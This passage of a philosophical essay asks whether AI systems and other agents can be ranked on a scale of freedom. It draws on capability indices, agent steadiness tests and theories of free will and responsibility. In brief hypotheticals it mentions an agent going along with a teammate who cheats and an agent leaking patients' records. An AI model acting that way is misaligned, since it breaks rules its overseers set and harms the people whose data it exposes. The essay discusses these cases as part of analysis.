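Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a single scale from such results, which Epoch AI now publishes in updated form as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

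score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the difficulty is 2 and the slope is 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores about 82 per cent and one with 1.5 scores about 18 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both of their benchmarks.

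The scale has no natural unit or zero. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a 10-point gain means the same thing anywhere on the index. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals. Even if the objection is right, the order of the models could still be sound, and calling one model "freer" than another requires only an order.

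A single capability estimate for each model worked well in the 2025 data, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything. Their formula implies that a model with a higher *C* will do better on every benchmark, so if it does worse on some, the formula can only treat this as prediction error. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

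Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* computed the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum had only positive weights and accounted for about half of the variation. The second accounted for much less, and separated models that were good at working as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models were at one end, which is why the title includes "Claudiness".

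The correlations may also look stronger than they are because the data cover several years. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will come out in the same order on almost any test, while models released within a few months of each other may not. In the same way, children between five and fifteen with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, but foot size is nearly useless for predicting vocabulary among fifteen-year-olds.

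Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why the scores rise together. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability improves performance on everything, and the "contingent" one is that developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal for freedom. If the contingent explanation is right, a developer that worked only on longer tasks and not on resisting pressure could build an agent that planned very well but went along with a teammate who cheated.

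### Freedom or general ability

The index probably wouldn't measure freedom even if it measured ability perfectly. Its benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve problems in fields such as mathematics, science and programming. They hardly test whether it follows a rule after seeing others break it, or returns to its goal after a long diversion, so the chemist who smokes against her own judgement would score very well on them.

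Steadiness does not reliably increase with general ability either. In Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini recovered from inherited drift better than several generally stronger models, and the capable Qwen3-235B was steady under pressure but ignored a real change in its instructions. These are only a few cases, but an index of general ability would have predicted them badly.

The index also can't rank the five systems. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks, and a thermostat or an ordinary chess program can't be tested on any of them. A specialised model that can be tested on them may score low despite being excellent at its own task, which is reasonable for an index of general capability.

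To find out whether freedom has a general factor of its own, researchers could test the same large group of systems on all four measures, then compare systems with similar general ability. If those that monitored themselves better still tended to resist distraction better, that would be some evidence of a common capacity for self-control. If the correlation disappeared, the apparent scale of freedom would be a scale of general ability. Nobody seems to have done this, and the existing evidence on single measures can't answer the question because it comes from different models on different tasks.

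### The model and its set-up

The same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools, memory and instructions. Dung's unaided language model has no efficacy and little autonomy. If an engineer gives it a command line and a program that starts it every morning, it gains some of both without further training. Dung also notes that a chatbot that can't carry information between conversations is severely limited in how far ahead it can plan. A file of notes would relax that limit.

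Such changes can reverse a ranking. With its usual tools and written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, compared with about five hours for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon is probably under an hour. So Astra ranks far above Opus 4.5 if it can write down its reasoning, and probably well below it otherwise. The figures come from different sets of tasks, but that can't alone explain such large gaps.

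Steadiness can change in the same way. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal partway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on ranked above Qwen3-235B, but with reasoning turned off it only tied.

Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate too much on models and should study the whole system of models, tools, people and surroundings, because interaction between the parts can produce abilities that none of them has alone. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) likewise classify systems partly by what they can act on and how they use memory. They refined their scheme with 43 real systems, which they found and classified with help from OpenAI's Deep Research agent.

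Ranking whole systems fits the idea that the candidate for freedom is the entire arrangement. Awkwardly, though, an agent that can call a chess program then gains that program's foresight in chess, much as a person would by buying the program. As with a separate monitor, we can reasonably count this gain as the agent's own if the agent decides when to consult the program and what to do with the answer, but not if the company routes every chess question to the program.

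Instructions are more like orders than tools. An employee whose manager tells her to care only about profit may behave much more single-mindedly, but she doesn't become a different person. The firm wording that kept Arike and colleagues' agents on course helped them in the same way. To compare two agents' capacities, testers should therefore give both the same instructions, or vary the instructions for both in the same way.

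Identical set-ups aren't always fair either, because a set-up designed for one model may suit another badly. The Epoch index draws on Epoch's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, and on results collected from elsewhere. Ho and colleagues note that the collected results generally don't use consistent set-ups, so some differences between models may be due to the programs around them.

To compare models rather than complete agents, we could test each model in a range of set-ups and record the profile it produces in each one. If one model's agents ranked higher in nearly all the set-ups, it would make sense to call that model the better basis for a free agent. If different models led in different set-ups, we could rank the particular agents, where their profiles allowed it, but not the models.

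## Whether a scale fits better than a yes-or-no verdict

Some agents may be freer than others, even if we can't rank every pair. Or each may be simply free or unfree, and differences in foresight and self-monitoring may be differences in something other than freedom. The philosopher Watkins thought it obvious that freedom is a matter of degree. He wrote this in 1975, then discovered that Dan O'Connor had written the same thing in 1972, and named the "trivial-sounding" principle after them both. But several well-known theories of free will contradict it.

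### The argument for a scale

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capacities that make an agent free, such as foresight and self-monitoring, come in degrees.
2. Freedom is nothing over and above these capacities.
3. No point on the range from less to more of them is a non-arbitrary boundary between unfree and free.
4. So freedom comes in degrees.

Few people doubt that foresight comes in degrees, but some of the other capacities look all-or-nothing. In Frankfurt's 1971 theory, someone either has a view about which of her desires should guide her actions or, like the wanton, has none. Amaya points out that Frankfurt soon amended the theory because people can be partly alienated from their own higher-order desires. For example, Priya might half endorse her wish to stop pleasing clients.

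Choosing varies in the same way. Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian, contrasts a driver who pulls away at a green light while thinking about lunch with a young official who agonizes for thirty seconds before taking a bribe. The official makes a choice and the driver hardly does, but van Inwagen doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between choosing and acting automatically.

### Whether freedom is more than control

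The claim that freedom consists only of these capacities is much more controversial. Libertarians reject it because they think a free choice must be undetermined. In their view, two agents could plan, weigh options and monitor themselves equally well, and only the one with undetermined choices would be free.

Libertarians can still accept degrees of free will. Mark Balaguer, whom Amaya quotes, describes a spectrum from uncaused choices to choices fully determined by earlier events, and thinks libertarians should allow different degrees of freedom along it. In *Degrees of Freedom* (2009), Timothy O'Connor (not the O'Connor whom Watkins honoured) holds that free choice varies along several dimensions, although it also requires a capacity that an agent either has or lacks. Brian Boeninger's dissertation, *Partial Freedom and Degrees of Moral Responsibility* (2011), argues that reasons, circumstances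 and character influence a free choice without settling it, and that stronger influences of certain kinds leave the agent less responsible. Boeninger thinks most people are influenced strongly enough to sharply reduce their responsibility.

It is hard to say which choices a libertarian should count as freest. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an official will take a bribe, his choice looks like a coin toss. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, he has hardly any opportunity to refuse. Fischer objects that our status as agents shouldn't depend on whether such a probability is 99 or 100 per cent. Random numbers from a quantum device could make a language model's choice of words undetermined, but few libertarians would call the model freer.

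Immanuel Kant's account of freedom left no room for degrees. He held that natural causes determine everything we can experience, so that with enough knowledge we could predict a person's conduct as surely as an eclipse. He placed freedom outside space and time, as a power to start a chain of causes. When a man tells a malicious lie, his temperament, circumstances and past may explain it completely, yet Kant considered the lie entirely his fault. He mocked compatibilist freedom as the freedom of a turnspit, a device that keeps roasting meat turning once someone has wound it up. He would presumably have said that a language-model agent, however complex, has only this kind of freedom.

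*Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* describes cases that don't fit this picture easily. Suppose you and I each steal a chicken, but somebody drugged you first. You are less responsible than I am, and how much less depends on how much control you lost. A 14-year-old thief is also less responsible than an adult. And if a person needs medication to control what she does, she seems to gain and lose freedom as she starts and stops taking it, which is puzzling if freedom is outside time.

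Kant wrote elsewhere that blame depends partly on whether someone acted in agitation or with cool deliberation. The paper argues that this is sensible but conflicts with his theory of freedom, and that three recent attempts to reconcile the two fail. If nobody can experience the kind of freedom Kant describes, no experiment can show whether a machine has it.

Sceptics about free will think no amount of control is enough for it. Galen Strawson argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for the way they are. They would have to have chosen it, but that choice would have depended on the way they already were, which raises the same problem. More self-control doesn't stop the regress, because an agent that revises its motives relies on other motives to do so. Compatibilists can accept this and reply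 that freedom doesn't require ultimate responsibility.

Derk Pereboom argues for scepticism with four cases about a man called Plum, who decides to kill someone. In the first, scientists manipulate Plum's brain at the time of the decision. In the second, they manipulated it long before. In the third, his community trained him to reason in the way that leads to the killing. In the fourth, he simply lives in a deterministic world. Plum satisfies compatibilist conditions for freedom in all four cases. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly unfree in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him free, so he is unfree in the fourth too. The compatibilist Michael McKenna reverses the argument, starting from the claim that Plum is free in the fourth case.

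Amaya compares both arguments to a familiar paradox. One is a small number, and adding 1 to a small number always seems to give another small number, so every number seems to be small. Repeatedly subtracting 1 from a trillion can "prove" in the same way that every number is large. If freedom has no sharp boundary, a chain of small steps can similarly lead from a true judgement to a false one. Pereboom rejects the comparison because he sees no relevant difference between the cases, however small, since causes beyond Plum's control determine Plum's decision in each. Amaya replies that outsiders influence Plum less with each case, and that it begs the question to assume this doesn't matter. The reply weakens Pereboom's argument but doesn't establish that Plum is free in the fourth case.

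Language models resemble Plum in the earlier cases more than most people do, because their developers shape their tendencies on purpose. If such shaping removes freedom, no improvement in foresight or self-monitoring will make these systems free. But our intuitions may be unreliable here. According to Amaya, Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney found that people consider an agent less free if that agent alone is determined than if everyone is. Some of the reluctance to call a trained system free may therefore come from how unusual its history is.

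### Proposed boundaries

A compatibilist who rejects these objections may still think that a particular capacity separates free systems from unfree ones. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, proposes the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. It distinguishes three levels:

- **Functional autonomy** is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without anyone directing the system in real time, as in a self-driving car.
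- **Strong free will** adds the ability to revise ultimate goals.
- **Moral responsibility** adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

The critique places all current AI, including the most advanced language models, no higher than functional autonomy. It argues that List's three conditions describe only that, and that calling it free will would let developers escape blame by claiming that "the system decided, not us". Such excuses are a danger, but they don't show that the conditions fall short of free will. Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, and hardly anyone infers from this that the employees lack free will.

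The ability to revise one's goals also seems to vary. A lawyer who has always put winning first might start refusing dishonest clients, rank winning below his family, or give up the law. He might be able to question his ambition but not his loyalty to his brother, or be able to do so at thirty but not at sixty. His ability to revise his goals depends on how many he can question, how central those goals are, and how strong a reason he needs to change them.

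The word "ultimate" doesn't remove the problem. If Tomas stops putting winning first because he cares more about honesty, winning was arguably never his ultimate goal. A defender of the boundary can answer that people's goals don't form a neat hierarchy, and that we revise each goal in light of the others. That seems right, but some revisions change more of what a person cares about than others, so the ability is again a matter of degree.

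A language-model agent could fall in the middle if it can rewrite the notes that state its priorities but can't change the tendencies it acquired in training. According to the critique, it would still lack strong free will, because revising goals requires caring about values, which requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. If a creature either has experiences or has none, this requirement might provide a sharp boundary, but that boundary would be consciousness rather than the revision of goals. The critique supports the requirement partly with evidence about when people ascribe free will, which is better evidence of how they use the term than of what freedom requires.

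Another possible boundary is the ability to grasp moral reasons, which seem different in kind from reasons of self-interest. Amaya accepts this difference but denies that it provides the boundary compatibilists need, because agents also differ in how well they respond to moral reasons. A man might see that it is wrong to lie to his friends but see nothing wrong with lying to tourists. Requiring an agent to respond to moral reasons in some fraction of possible situations would be arbitrary, because we have no reason to choose 60 per cent over 61. A boundary based on grasping moral reasons would also exclude the great apes, which List thinks plausibly have free will.

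List's own boundary is where the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as choosing. This too is a matter of degree, because an explanation can be slightly or far better than its rivals, and List requires it to be "clearly" superior without specifying by how much.

A cutoff at the point where a capacity first appears is less arbitrary than one higher on the scale. A system that can't plan, compare options or monitor itself at all differs from one that can do a little of any of these. But that cutoff sets the minimum very low, since a thermostat with a fault sensor monitors itself a little.

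A boundary higher up could also be non-arbitrary if several things changed there together. Water that cools from 1°C to -1°C changes little in temperature, but it freezes, expands and can bear weight. If systems that gained slightly more ability to revise their goals also became much better at resisting manipulation and correcting their mistakes, we would have a good reason to draw the line there. Nobody seems to have found such a change. A gap between existing systems would be weaker evidence, because engineers could build a system that fills it.

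### Vague boundaries and range properties

As with vehicles in the park, a blurred boundary does not show that freedom comes in degrees. Amaya discusses a related objection based on college admissions, where applicants' grades vary but each applicant is either admitted or not. Amaya replies that this objection works only if there is a suitable threshold, and that the usual theories of free will provide no sharp one. The threshold would have to be vague, like the one for adulthood. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, yet everyone who counts as an adult may count equally. Amaya therefore concludes that "free" is vague whether or not it is graded. The argument for a scale needs further support, such as evidence that clearly free agents can differ in how free they are.

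A yes-or-no distinction can have a vague boundary. No particular minute separates day from night, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Epistemicists even think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. When people need a precise line, they can stipulate one, as countries do when they set a voting age. The vagueness of "free will" is therefore no reason to say that a thermostat is slightly free.

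In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls named all-or-nothing properties that depend on graded ones "range properties". One of his examples was being inside a circle, a property that all points within the circle have equally, however far they are from the centre. *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris, 2023) presents range properties as one of the most promising explanations of how people with unequal capacities can be moral equals.

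Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, explains how Rawls used the idea. Rawls thought people are owed equal justice because they are moral persons, which requires at least a minimal sense of justice, meaning an ability to understand principles of justice and act on them. Some people have a much stronger sense of justice than others, but all who reach the minimum are equally moral persons. Critics object that if this ability is valuable enough to give people their status, more of it should give them a higher status. Andersson replies that Rawls was concerned with fair terms of cooperation. Anyone able to cooperate can claim fair terms, and being better at cooperating doesn't strengthen the claim.

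Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that society constructs people's moral and political status, and that this status should depend on the range property and not directly on the capacities that underlie it. Such a constructed status resembles Dennett's Moral Agents Club.

Whether differences above a minimum matter depends on what the status is for. Two tenants who understand a lease well enough to sign it are equally bound by it, even if one plans further ahead. But if both break a promise that one found much harder to keep, we may blame that one less. Rawls's reasons for ignoring such differences concern equality between people, so they don't automatically apply to machines. A hospital comparing two AI agents has good reason to care if one is much easier to manipulate, even if both are above the minimum.

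### Diminished responsibility in criminal law

Courts have long had to give yes-or-no verdicts on incapacities that vary in degree. Kaiserman describes how, in the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale recognised "partial insanity" but thought it didn't excuse a crime. In Scotland, George Mackenzie argued that if complete madness removes punishment, partial madness should reduce it in proportion.

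Scottish practice moved in Mackenzie's direction. Juries could find a disturbed killer guilty and recommend royal mercy. In the Dingwall case of 1867, the judge invited the jury to convict the defendant of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind, though it fell short of insanity. The lesser conviction gave the court more choice of sentence. In 1957, Parliament introduced a similar defence in England, called diminished responsibility, but only for murder. A nineteenth-century English lawyer had wanted to go further and give juries an extra verdict for defendants who were guilty but whose self-control was "diminished by insanity".

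Moore sees no conflict between the law's verdicts and a continuous scale. He thinks the law often attaches a yes-or-no remedy to something that varies continuously, and he admits that any exact line on his own measure would be partly arbitrary.

The defence, like the reduced blame for the recovering alcoholic, doesn't prove that freedom comes in degrees. Yes-or-no verdicts don't prove that freedom is all-or-nothing either, because a court must convict or acquit even if people differ by small degrees. Following the law's example, regulators could assign AI systems to a few categories even if the underlying capacities vary continuously, and add a category when the existing ones produce unfair results.

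### A minimum with degrees above it

On a mixed view, an agent must reach a minimum to be free at all, and agents above it can be more or less free. Coates and Swenson treat moral responsibility this way. In their example, Marcia and Thomas both reach the minimum, but Thomas is more responsible.

The mixed view has two versions. Suppose we could score control from 0 to 100 and the minimum for freedom were 40. In the first version, the freedom of an agent above the minimum equals its whole score, so an agent that scores 60 has 60 units of freedom. In the second, its freedom equals only the part of its score above 40, so the same agent has 20.

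| Agent | Control | Freedom as the whole score | Freedom as the excess over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Suppose a system needs a control score of at least 40 to have any freedom, and that A scores 41 and B scores 39. If a system above the minimum has freedom equal to its whole score, a 2-point difference in control makes a 41-point difference in freedom. That would make sense only if something important changed at 40. If freedom is only the excess over the minimum, A and B are almost equally free. Moving the minimum to 42 would then change nobody's score by more than 2 points, so this version works better when the minimum is vague. It also fits how we treat children, whom we start to blame a little when they are just old enough to know better.

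A scale still needs a minimum, even if little changes at that point, because without one, anything with any control at all has some freedom. With a minimum, we can say that a chess program is unfree and still accept that it controls its moves better than a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

### What the views imply for the five systems

Sceptics count none of the five systems as free, and libertarians and Kant would presumably count only the adult human. Compatibilist views differ more from one another. The table below includes one that takes List's threshold, explanation by choices, as the minimum for free will and adds degrees above it. Where a view's defenders haven't said how they would place a system, its placement is inferred from the view's criteria.

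| System | Scale with no minimum | Minimum at explanation by choices | Minimum at conscious revision of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | At the bottom | Unfree | Unfree |
| Chess program | A little free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Chatbot | Freer than the chess program | Borderline | Unfree |
| Language-model agent | Usually freer than a chatbot | Free if choices best explain its conduct, to a degree that varies | Unfree |
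| Adult human | Freest overall, though not on every measure | Free, usually to a high degree | Free |

### Disputes about words and disputes about the world

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the term "free will", the dispute over the chess program largely disappears. McCarthy gives the program a little free will and List gives it none, but both can agree that it compares the consequences of its moves, does nothing except play chess and deserves no blame for losing. They disagree about whether to call this free will.

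The dispute about language-model agents is also partly verbal. The critique of List equates "functional autonomy" with what he calls free will. But some disagreement would remain even without either term. The critique holds that an agent without conscious experience can't care about values, so values can't lead it to revise its ultimate goals. List treats consciousness as a separate matter and need not accept that. Researchers could test whether an agent revises its standing priorities for good reasons and then acts on the new ones. Success wouldn't show that the agent cares about anything, but it would make it harder to explain what feelings add to its ability to revise its goals.

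People can also agree about every fact and still recommend different things. Sceptics like Pereboom think nobody deserves punishment in the basic sense, and accepting that view would change how courts treat people whether or not any machine is free. If responsibility requires freedom, someone who sets a strict minimum for freedom should never hold an agent below it responsible, however close the agent comes, while someone who accepts a scale might assign that agent a small share of blame.

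An AI system's share of responsibility need not reduce anyone else's. If two burglars carry a safe out of a house together, each can be fully to blame. So even if a language-model agent were slightly responsible for leaking patients' records, the company that deployed it without checking its work could be just as much at fault as if the agent bore no responsibility. The fear that developers will use an AI system's freedom as an excuse is therefore a reason to reject that excuse, whichever view of freedom is right.

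Engineers would also get different advice under the two views. If freedom comes in degrees, an agent that gets slightly better at resisting manipulation can count as slightly freer. On a strict threshold view, the same improvement adds no freedom unless it takes the agent past the minimum. Engineers will want the improvement either way because it makes the agent safer to use, so this difference matters less in practice than the disagreement over blame.

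### A thermostat at the bottom of the scale

An ordinary thermostat scores zero on all four measures, so including it doesn't show, as critics may say, that the scale must be measuring something other than freedom. A bank balance can also be zero, and nobody infers from this that its owner has a little money.

The thermostat with a fault sensor is a harder case, because it scores slightly above zero for self-monitoring. Someone who accepts a scale with no minimum could insist that it is slightly free, just as a single grain of sand weighs something. But freedom may be less like weight than like being a heap. Whether grains form a heap depends on how many there are, but a single grain isn't a slight heap. If freedom is like this, the four measures are measures of control, and a system becomes free only when it has enough control of the right kinds.

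A chess program can be freer than a thermostat even if neither is free, just as a three-centimetre seedling is taller than a two-centimetre one though neither is tall. The comparison therefore doesn't commit us to saying that thermostats are slightly free. Critics who think that freedom requires more than control will say that the scale measures something other than freedom at every point, and that an adult human's place near the top is no better evidence of freedom than the thermostat's place at the bottom.
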